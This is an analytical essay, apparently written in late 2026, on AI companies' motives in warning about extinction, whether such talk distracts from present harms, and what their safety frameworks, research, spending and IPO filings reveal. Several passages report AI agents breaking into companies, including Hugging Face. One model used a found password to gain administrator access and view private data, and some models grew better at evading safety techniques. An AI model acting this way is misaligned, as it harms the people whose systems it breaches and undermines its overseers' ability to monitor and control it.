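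Altman changed his mind after an actual attack by his own models, which is a good reason to do so. His interests had also shifted. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares, rivals had already called for restraint, and a shared slowdown would keep whichever company was ahead in the lead. Both explanations could be true. Unlike Amodei, Altman expressed less concern in public when a binding law was close, so his response to a future bill would be a better test of his present position than another essay. If he supports a bill that restricts OpenAI, the cynical explanations will be much less convincing.

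### Selling chips and cloud services

Huang has at least as much at stake as the people he accuses. Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, according to Obsolete, and each new data centre adds to demand for its chips. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Bomey that Huang is "talking his own book", an investor's phrase for promoting what one owns, but is also "genuinely a techno-optimist".

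All three accusations could also be made against Huang. His optimism is a more direct way to promote chips than warnings are to promote AI models. When he told G20 ministers that being left behind was the worst possible outcome, he was addressing governments that might build data centres. *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that he opposes new AI laws and helped win support for an agreement on AI safety principles that Zuckerberg had drafted for the White House. Talk of future danger might delay rules on present harm, but regulating only actual harm also delays rules on future danger.

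Nvidia also sells protection. Eighteen days after Huang suggested that the cybersecurity industry was creating a problem to generate demand, Nvidia launched its platform for controlling agents. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, said the platform could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. The part that monitors agents runs on Nvidia's processors, and Hong (2026) observes in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI* that more security against rogue agents would also raise demand for chips. By Huang's reasoning at Goldman Sachs, that should make people suspicious of Nvidia. A more sensible view is that the problem is real and Nvidia sells a partial remedy, which is also what Anthropic would say about Mythos.

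Nadella's emphasis on diffusion closely matches how Microsoft's cloud business earns revenue. When he complains that a few model makers capture the value, he is criticizing companies that compete with Microsoft for customers. But his admission that he had been wrong about alignment doesn't help sell cloud services, so it deserves more weight than his enthusiasm.

Early statements help Amodei's case but can't help Huang's in the same way, because Huang has run Nvidia since it was founded in 1993 and has always had a stake in chips when discussing AI. But people without such a stake share some of his doubts, including the academics Narayanan and Kapoor and the superforecasters who put the risk of extinction at 0.38%.

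### How much a motive should count

An AI company's warning about a risk may be true even if the company benefits from giving it. That benefit is a reason to give the company's word less weight and to check the evidence for the risk directly.

The reduction in weight follows from a standard rule of probability:

odds after a warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't)

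Suppose a listener starts with a 10% estimate of serious danger. A disinterested expert would warn 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't, so a warning multiplies the odds by four and raises the estimate to about 31%. A company that profits from fear would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it weren't, so its warning raises the estimate only to about 11%. The company's motive makes its warning nearly useless as evidence, but gives the listener no reason to lower the estimate below 10%.

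The same reasoning applies to reassurances. If a chip maker would call AI safe 95% of the time when it is safe and 90% of the time when it isn't, hearing the company say so should lower an estimated 10% chance that AI is unsafe to about 9.5%.

Companies' claims about risk deserve the most skepticism when nobody else can check them. Independent researchers can study whether models deceive people, and Hugging Face could examine the attack on its own systems. But outsiders can't fully assess how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, because the company redacted parts of METR's study. Those redactions also protect its commercial secrets.

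Trust in a person should also fall when their statements follow their interests, as Altman's did in 2024, and rise when the statements go against those interests. According to Stan, citing The Wall Street Journal, Huang and other executives questioned Amodei about his warnings at a White House lunch on 29 September 2026, and he answered that it was important to be honest. An honest person and a dishonest one would both give that answer, so it is much weaker evidence of honesty than Anthropic's report that its own model had ignored signs it was attacking a real company.

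When a company says that AI is dangerous and that it is the right company to build it, the second claim deserves more suspicion. Hinton, Bengio and many academics also warn that AI is dangerous, and they gain nothing if customers choose Claude over ChatGPT. Claiming to be the careful developer brings a company customers, staff and investors, and much of the evidence for that claim comes from the company itself.

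## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The distraction argument is that warnings of extinction could draw attention away from present harms, even if everyone who gives them is sincere. Unlike the accusation of postponement, it concerns the effect of the warnings, not their purpose. Its best-known statement is a 2023 Nature editorial, which urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, quotes the editorial's statement that fearmongering about existential risk is "not constructive", while serious discussion of actual risks is constructive.

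### The premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews. One of the seven authors works for a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute. Their version has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - hype about AI and investment in it increase;
   - technology executives dominate the debate on AI policy and argue for regulating themselves;
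   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
   - political leaders concentrate their bills on AI that doesn't exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

For each effect, they ask whether it is real, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, and they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction, since its success attracted investors and alarmed people at the same time. Money and power probably explain executives' prominence in the AI debate better than talk of extinction does, since tobacco and energy executives dominated the debates about their own industries while playing risks down.

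They find little sign that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. Google took Gemini's image generator offline in 2024 over a present harm, its biased and historically inaccurate pictures. They add that frightening people about the future would be a risky way for companies to avoid regulation. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks.

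Against the second premise, they argue that attention isn't always zero-sum, because rules on today's systems may also make catastrophe less likely. They concede some trade-offs. Removing bias from training data, for example, helps reduce discrimination but may do nothing to prevent a loss of control over AI.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. Their objections to the proposed causes of distraction are stronger than their objections to the conclusion, where much of the evidence is that interest in present harms held steady or grew while talk of extinction grew. The critics' claim depends on how much interest there would have been without that talk. If coverage of biased algorithms rose by 20% in a year but would have risen by 50% without the extinction stories, the critics would still be right. They also don't need to show all four effects, since any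 one of them could distract people.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) side with the critics in a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They find many bold claims with little support, including definitions of dangerous AI that depend on machines becoming conscious. They argue that such speculation hinders efforts to regulate present harms. Their political examples include Ursula von der Leyen's speech on extinction and Yoshua Bengio's appointment as chair of a working group on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

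These examples show that the idea has reached politics, but not that it has displaced other concerns. The review also says that the investor Marc Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy, which is an odd claim, since he publicly dismissed the danger in 2023.

### What extinction could crowd out

Talk of extinction could distract the public, the press, lawmakers or research funders from present harms, and evidence about one group does not show whether it distracts the others. Researchers have studied the public most, but distraction is least likely there, because a person who starts to fear extinction can still fear for her job. The other groups have to choose what to leave out, since a front page has room for only a few stories, a legislative committee can hold only a limited number of hearings, and a foundation can spend each dollar only once.

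*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike AI, similarly concludes that the survey evidence counts against the claim that talk of extinction distracts individuals. It leaves open whether such talk affects who sets the agenda, where funding goes and what regulators attend to. Swoboda and colleagues point out that organisations working on AI ethics have continued to receive money. Their funding has therefore not collapsed, but they might have received more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

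### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The best evidence on the public comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They balanced the samples by gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

| Study | Date | Participants |
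| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 Americans |
| 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons |
| 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 Americans |

The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and their opening lines in the style of The New York Times, so that the groups would see different content in the same tone. One group read five headlines about existential threats, another read five about immediate dangers, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none.

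Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures. *Capability* was whether AI would or could cause the outcome. *Likelihood* was the chance of it happening within ten years, and *impact* was how significant it would be if it happened. Study 1 used only capability. The researchers decided this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those two separately in Study 2 and used all three measures in Study 3.

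The table shows how ratings changed among people who read the existential headlines. The last column gives the probability, adjusted for the number of tests, of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
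| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about existential risk made AI seem more capable of existential harm. Six of the seven results for immediate harm were also increases, though only one was clearly more than chance. In every group, people thought immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses were more likely than existential ones.

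The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in Study 3, but a smaller fall is still possible. The range calculated from that study's published p-value runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. Half the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, which might also explain some of the difference.

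The impact ratings call for caution because participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones, although hardly anything could have a greater impact than the end of humanity. They may have given high scores to everything or not taken the existential outcomes literally.

### What five headlines can't test

The experiments measure what people say just after reading five headlines, while the distraction argument is about years of coverage. Participants, including those in the control group, may already have seen dozens of headlines about extinction, since the statement on extinction made news around the world in 2023. The experiments therefore show the effect of reading a few more.

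A survey may also remove the distraction it is meant to measure, because asking people about a present harm reminds them of it. Outside surveys, distraction mostly means not thinking about such harms. Someone who reads about extinction every week may never think about the software that screens job applicants until a researcher asks how likely AI is to discriminate.

Rating scales also let people give every risk a high score, while ranking the risks would force them to choose. Hoes and Gilardi included rankings in their first two studies, but their published conclusion depends on the ratings. A stronger test would show groups of people different news for several weeks and then ask what worries them about AI, without suggesting answers.

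No replication or published reply seems to have appeared since April 2025. The closest thing to a test of longer exposure is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026, before and after they heard the arguments. It asked how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was, how confident they were, and how much priority they would give to preventing one. Answers to these questions can't show whether the talk distracted people from present harms, and people who choose to attend such a talk are unusual.

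### Which messages move people

On 20 and 21 October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to find out which would persuade people to act. Its four authors work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI. They take extinction seriously and want the public to demand rules that would reduce the risk of it. They ran the test to learn what campaigners should talk about to create that demand.

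There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The researchers used *maximum difference scaling*. Each person answered 15 questions and saw each message about three times. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the person had to pick the most and the least compelling, so people could not call everything important.

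Jobs scored highest on average, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk scored lowest overall and lowest or second-lowest in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Inequality also did poorly, which is a problem for anyone hoping to rally the public around the fair distribution of AI's benefits. The concern evidently works better when framed as a threat to people's jobs. Even that framing has limits, since people in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

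The method ranks messages only against each other, so a theme could come last and still move people. It also measures only what people find compelling in a survey, and nobody checked whether they later signed a petition. Each theme had only three messages, so one odd message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, pulled down the average for mental health. The researchers had already argued that extinction is a poor theme because people avoid thinking about death and have no experience to compare extinction with. Their choice of messages may have helped to confirm this.

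If the ranking is right, extinction probably does not dominate the public's worries, though it could still take up the time of editors and lawmakers.

### How much of the news is about extinction

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language news articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to list the negative effects each article described, which yielded 47,731 effects from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers then sorted a random sample of 1,060 effects by hand. Of these, 38 (3.6%) were existential risks and 140 (13.2%) were economic harms, including lost jobs.

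The study also found that 7.2% of those 16,312 articles mentioned existential risk. This figure is higher than the first partly because one article can describe several effects. It is also less reliable, because GPT-4o did the sorting. When the researchers checked its work against the hand-coded sample, a quarter of the effects it had labelled existential belonged in other categories. The instructions in the appendix define existential threats, apparently by mistake, as unequal access to AI. GPT-4o still found 95% of the examples that people had labelled existential, so it probably relied on the category's name. By the same count, 25% of articles mentioned economic harm, 14% privacy, 13% discrimination and 2% the environment.

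Existential risk appeared in 9% of the articles from Europe and the Middle East, and in 23% of those from right-leaning outlets in Australia and New Zealand. In every region, it appeared far less often than economic harm or legal problems such as privacy and discrimination. Extinction is too small a part of this coverage to have displaced much reporting on other harms. Environmental harm received very little attention, but extinction stories are unlikely to be the reason, since economic stories were more than three times as common.

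The sample excludes paywalled articles and articles in languages other than English. It also ends nearly two years before AI agents broke into real companies and Amodei called for a slowdown, so the share in autumn 2026 may be much higher.

Newer research on AI discourse suggests how distraction might work but doesn't measure it. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people faced with so much news about AI fall back on familiar frames, which makes nuanced positions hard to promote. Someone who already thinks of AI in terms of runaway machines could then overlook news about how employers use it. The professionals they interviewed also struggled to decide who is responsible for AI's effects, and talk of AI acting by itself might make that harder by drawing attention away from the people who build and use it. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) reports that North American news emphasizes caution more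 than innovation. However, it counts privacy, fairness, safety and risk all as caution, so it can't show whether attention to one kind of danger reduces attention to another.

### Polls after the slowdown call

Americans have become more worried about both extinction and jobs, whereas worry about jobs should have fallen if extinction were replacing present harms in people's minds. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern about the end of humanity rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, though it barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Saad (2026), in Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that the share of workers who worry that technology will make their own job obsolete rose by seven points in a year to 27%. In March 2026, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce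 job opportunities (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), up from 56% in April 2025, according to GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026).

Most of these measurements of job worries are too early to reflect the slowdown call. Gallup published its figure three days after Amodei's essay, so it must have done most or all of its interviews before the essay appeared. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, offers a better comparison. It found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March, although the break-ins and the slowdown call had dominated much of the news about AI in between. This is some evidence that talk of extinction doesn't distract from present harms, but it is weak because more capable AI could have raised both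 kinds of worry and hidden a smaller distracting effect.

The polls are much less useful for deciding which danger people fear more, because the answer depends on the wording. Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll from May and June in which 3,008 registered voters were asked whether extinction was *likely*. Quinnipiac asked whether people were *concerned* that AI *could potentially* threaten human survival. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could answer no to the first question and yes to the second. Questions about jobs also vary. Pew Research Center (2026) asked about jobs across the country, while Gallup asked workers about their own.

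| Subject | Broad question | Narrow question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | 73% are very or somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll, September) | 27% think extinction from AI is likely (Jain, May–June) |
| Jobs | 71% expect AI to lead to fewer American jobs over 20 years (Pew Research Center, June) | 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete (Saad, September) |

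A writer could report that Americans fear extinction far more than unemployment by comparing the 73% with the 27% of workers, or report the reverse by comparing the 71% with the 27% of voters.

Headlines can also distort poll results. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September poll in which about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) covers what appears to be the same poll, by Politico, but people can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

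Some survey findings hold even when the questions are worded differently. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them, even though many people chose a middle answer when the pollster offered one. In the survey reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from 18 September, most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and they were also concerned about jobs.

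Yet only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll put AI among their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out. More than nine in ten of those who thought AI likely to cause extinction cared more about at least two other issues. At least until June 2026, other political issues were drawing attention away from extinction, and there was little sign that extinction was drawing attention away from them.

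### Whether talk of benefits and jobs hides catastrophe

If fear of extinction can distract people from lost jobs, then talk of jobs, or of AI's benefits, might make them complacent about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi could test part of this, because one of their groups read only about benefits. Their article gives effect sizes only for the existential headlines, but they have published the data, so other researchers could make the comparison.

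The polls suggest that people can be hopeful and worried about AI at the same time. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which covers a survey of 18 to 21 September, reports that concern about AI was growing among Americans, many of whom still expected big benefits from it. That optimism may have slowed the rise in concern.

Talk of jobs might even help to prevent catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that people who are angry about jobs or about chatbots that harm children will demand safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also apply to more dangerous systems. They cite environmental policy as a precedent, where separate campaigns about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single cause.

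They admit that this may not happen. Lawmakers could respond to a teenager's suicide with only an age limit for chatbots. That might protect some children, but it would not stop an AI agent from breaking into a company's computers, and a legislature that had just passed an age limit might feel less pressure to take up AI again.

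## What companies' rules, research and money show about their priorities

A company's conduct is better evidence of how it ranks the dangers of AI than its executives' speeches are, if that conduct requires a sacrifice that a company with other priorities would refuse to make. Speeches are weak evidence because an executive can easily give the same one whatever the company's real priorities are. Polls can show only how the public ranks the dangers.

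The economist Michael Spence worked out the reasoning in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, employers can't see which applicants are able, but they can see who has a degree. A degree that teaches nothing useful can still be evidence of ability, but only if able people find it easier to earn. Similarly, an expensive act by an AI company is evidence that it cares about a risk only if an indifferent company would not find the act worthwhile.

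OpenAI's conduct in summer 2026 partly meets this standard. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and on 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. An indifferent company might also have improved its security, since a second attack could have led to lawsuits. The hold on the largest run is stronger evidence, because OpenAI could have tightened its security and kept training.

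Anthropic's dispute with the American military was also expensive. The company refused to allow the government every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Department of War also designated the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. The refusal may have pleased staff and some customers, but a company that cared only about revenue would probably have agreed. The refusal is stronger evidence of Anthropic's fear of concentrated power than of how it ranks extinction against lost jobs.

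Single episodes like these can mislead. Companies' rules for themselves, published research, donations and political spending, and statements to investors give broader evidence of what they do.

### Which harms trigger precautions

A safety framework is a developer's published policy saying which dangerous abilities trigger which precautions. The table lists the main triggers at four companies.

| Company and framework | Triggers |
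| --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with new ones; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical abilities; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
| Meta, February 2025, extended in April 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control |

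None of the four has a trigger for job loss or for an unequal division of AI's gains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest. A model crosses the policy's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic set this threshold because it worries about how fast AI would then improve, not about the researchers' livelihoods.

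The same policy does address concentrated power. Anthropic treats automated research as dangerous partly because it could quickly upset the global balance of power. The company recommends that any developer at this stage restrict what its staff, including the chief executive, can do with the models.

A framework costs a company money only if it can stop the company from doing something profitable. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

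Anthropic's remaining promise is conditional. If it has an extremely capable model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Amodei estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition will seldom hold. The six-week training delay in November was therefore probably voluntary. That makes it better evidence of Anthropic's priorities, but Anthropic could choose differently next time.

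OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of danger, High and Critical. In 2025, the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the company for not yet having decided how to respond to a Critical model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It required its strictest security for work involving Astra, left many jobs paused until they met the new standard, and extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company confirmed the Critical rating in September, its first at that level.

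The framework therefore changed what OpenAI did, at some cost. But the company was still defining its security requirements when it needed to meet them, and a developer that does this can choose requirements it is able to meet. Outsiders can therefore learn more from the delay than from OpenAI's eventual judgment that its safeguards were sufficient.

### Whether a framework could cover jobs

The lack of a trigger for job loss would be damning only if a developer could reasonably set one, and OpenAI's criteria nearly rule out such a trigger. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability qualifies only if its danger meets all five criteria: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

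If the 400,000 bookkeepers in the earlier example each earned $50,000 a year, they would lose a total of $20 billion a year. OpenAI counts damage as severe when it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, so the loss would take at least ten years to qualify, and employers and customers would gain much of what the bookkeepers lost. The harm is also gradual, and machines have replaced workers for centuries. OpenAI chose criteria that suit sudden disasters, so slow harms were unlikely to meet them.

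Withholding a model because it might eliminate jobs is also difficult in practice. A developer can test before release whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but the number of jobs it eliminates depends on the decisions of thousands of employers and may not be clear for years. If one company withheld a bookkeeping model, a rival might sell a similar one within months. Withholding it would also protect bookkeepers at the expense of the small businesses that pay them, and AI companies have no democratic mandate to make that choice.

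These are good objections to a halt, but a trigger can lead to a milder response. In 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a test that compares models with experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. A company could promise that when a model matched professionals on most of an occupation's tasks, it would warn the government six months before releasing the model and then regularly publish figures on how employers used it. A promise about access would be even easier to make, because developers set their own prices. Anthropic already measures use by country and could promise to cut prices wherever its usage index fell below a set level.

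Law also explains part of the gap. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk, which excludes lost wages. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices, still based on the Preparedness Framework, met Californian and European rules. Six days later, OpenAI (2026) addressed jobs elsewhere, listing "workforce and economic transition" among its public policy priorities, along with education and deepfakes. Similarly, Anthropic says its usage rules and its research on society address concerns outside its scaling policy.

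The frameworks are good evidence that these companies take misuse and loss of control seriously enough to write rules about them, but only weak evidence that the companies are indifferent to workers. Still, a company can now set itself binding rules on engineered viruses, while on jobs it only makes recommendations to governments, and those recommendations don't constrain the company until a legislature acts.

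### What the companies research

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) measured priorities by counting papers. It found that 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, about one in eight, dealt with safety or reliability. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from six American universities.

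The researchers grouped the safety papers by topic and by the stage of a model's life. Alignment and testing belong mainly to the stage before release, while bias, medical errors and misleading content matter most once people are using a model. They found that companies increasingly focused on the earlier stage and that their attention to bias had declined. They also found large gaps in work on healthcare, finance, misinformation, addictive features and copyright.

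Alignment research can address both present harms and existential risk, so the companies' work on it is weaker evidence than it first appears for critics who think they neglect present harms. A method that makes a model follow instructions may help to prevent a loss of control, and it also makes the model more useful to an insurer. The companies would have paid for much of this work even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction, so it is poor evidence of what they fear.

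The count is even less informative about the distribution of AI's gains, because it covers research on safety and reliability, which wouldn't normally include a study of wages. Anthropic started its Economic Index in February 2025, a month before the sample ends, and Microsoft's estimates of AI use by country came later. No newer count of the companies' papers by topic seems to have appeared, so it is hard to say whether economic research has grown faster than alignment research since the sample ended.

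Paper counts also give a short note the same weight as a project that took fifty people a year. They miss anything a company keeps secret, which may include its most valuable safety work. Figures for staff and computing power would be much better, but companies rarely publish them.

### Gifts, grants and pledges

The amounts that companies and their founders have promised differ enormously, and the largest promises are the least specific.

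| Commitment | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's policy grants, April 2026 | Up to $100,000 each | Ideas for sharing AI's gains and managing the transition |
| Anthropic's economic research grants, 2025 | Up to $50,000 each | Studies of AI's effects on work and the economy |
| Microsoft Elevate, July 2025 | $4 billion over five years, partly in its own technology | AI training; schools and non-profits |
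| OpenAI Foundation, October 2025 | $25 billion, with no deadline | Health and disease; protection against AI's dangers |
| Pledge by Anthropic's founders | 80% of their equity | Left to each founder |

OpenAI offered its grants along with its industrial policy paper, which proposed a public wealth fund for every citizen. A grant of $100,000 might pay one researcher for a year. The grants are a reasonable way to collect ideas, but they cost so little that OpenAI could easily afford them even if it had no interest in the subject.

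The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has made a more serious commitment of $25 billion. When it announced this, it held about 26% of the business, a stake worth about $130 billion. The commitment's two purposes roughly match the two concerns, since cures spread AI's benefits and safety work is meant to limit its dangers. The foundation didn't say how it would divide the money. It could spend $24 billion on medicine and $1 billion on safety, or the reverse, and still keep its promise, so the commitment doesn't show which concern it ranks higher.

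Under the founders' pledge, a founder with $10 billion in shares would give away $8 billion. This is directly relevant to Amodei's worry about huge private fortunes, but each founder can choose the causes, so the pledge doesn't show which danger any of them ranks first. It also doesn't spread control of the company. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the founders can give the shares away and keep their majority of the votes on most matters, and Mowshowitz expects them to run the company indefinitely through a special class of share.

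Microsoft's conduct fits Nadella's emphasis on spreading the use of AI and keeping the public's permission for it. In January 2026 the company promised to pay enough for power that its data centres wouldn't raise local residents' electricity bills, and not to ask for cuts in local property taxes. That promise costs Microsoft money and addresses a grievance people have. Its AI training programme is weaker evidence of these priorities, because people who learn AI on Microsoft's products may become its customers.

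Total spending on safety would be the most useful figure, but companies disclose only parts of it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team researching how to control superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received close to that share, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month. The 20% that OpenAI now reports for monitoring is relative to the computing power used by the activity it monitors. If that activity used a quarter of the company's computing power, monitoring would add 5% to the company's total.

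Anthropic's largest commitments are to its own growth. Mills reports that the company has promised to spend $750 billion on computing, some of which it must pay regardless of demand for its products. A long pause would leave it paying for machines it wasn't fully using, so these contracts make the slowdown its chief executive recommends more expensive for the company.

### Elections and a leaked bill

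AI companies and their executives also spent heavily on the 2026 American elections. In February Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. A rival group, Leading the Future, opposes separate AI rules in each state and said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta was preparing to spend about $65 million through its own groups.

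These early figures leave out the last months of the campaign, when groups usually spend the most. Anthropic's gift was also small relative to its reserves, at about 0.015% of the $131 billion that, by Mowshowitz's account, it had on hand in October. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donation is uncertain evidence about OpenAI's priorities. Both sides were fighting mainly over how strictly to regulate AI, and little of the money went to the issue of who should receive AI's gains.

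Lobbying records also show little about companies' priorities. American companies must report how much they spend on lobbying and which subjects they discuss, but not how much they spend on each subject or what they ask for, so a leaked draft is unusually useful evidence.

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the draft would not require model evaluators to have a licence, and would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

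The part about courts is hardest to reconcile with Amodei's speeches. In June he had proposed rules based on aviation's, which require manufacturers to prove safety. Under the draft, officials would have to show that a model is dangerous and that the danger is imminent. Showing imminence could be very difficult. Even with all the records, Anthropic took until September to decide that its models' break-ins were a sign of misalignment.

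Anthropic may have written a bill it thought Congress would pass, since a stricter one that failed would protect nobody. A company that wanted no regulation wouldn't have proposed letting courts block its products, unless it expected the states to do something worse. On balance, the draft suggests that Anthropic wants federal rules against catastrophe, but weaker ones than its chief executive has called for in public.

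### What Anthropic told investors

In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warns of existential risks to humanity and says that AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that erode trust, harm society and destabilise world politics.

Ortutay counts 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page IPO filing, or 28%. SpaceX used 38 of more than 250 pages, about 15% at most. But the length of a risk section is a poor measure of how worried a company is. Mills found that Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words on its risks, nearly three-quarters of Anthropic's total, though few people expect quantum computers to end humanity. Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common.

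Companies have a legal incentive to add warnings to their filings. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly issued shares can sue if the company left an important fact out of its filing, and they don't have to prove that it meant to deceive them. Suppose another paragraph costs $20,000 in lawyers' time and lowers the chance of losing a $1 billion lawsuit by one in 10,000. It saves $100,000 on average, so the lawyers should add it even if readers don't need the warning.

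Warning that something *could* happen protects a company from liability, but admitting that it *has* happened may help someone sue. The filing's specific disclosures are therefore its most informative parts. Anthropic discloses break-ins by its models, including one in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and viewed a person's private information. It also says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline.

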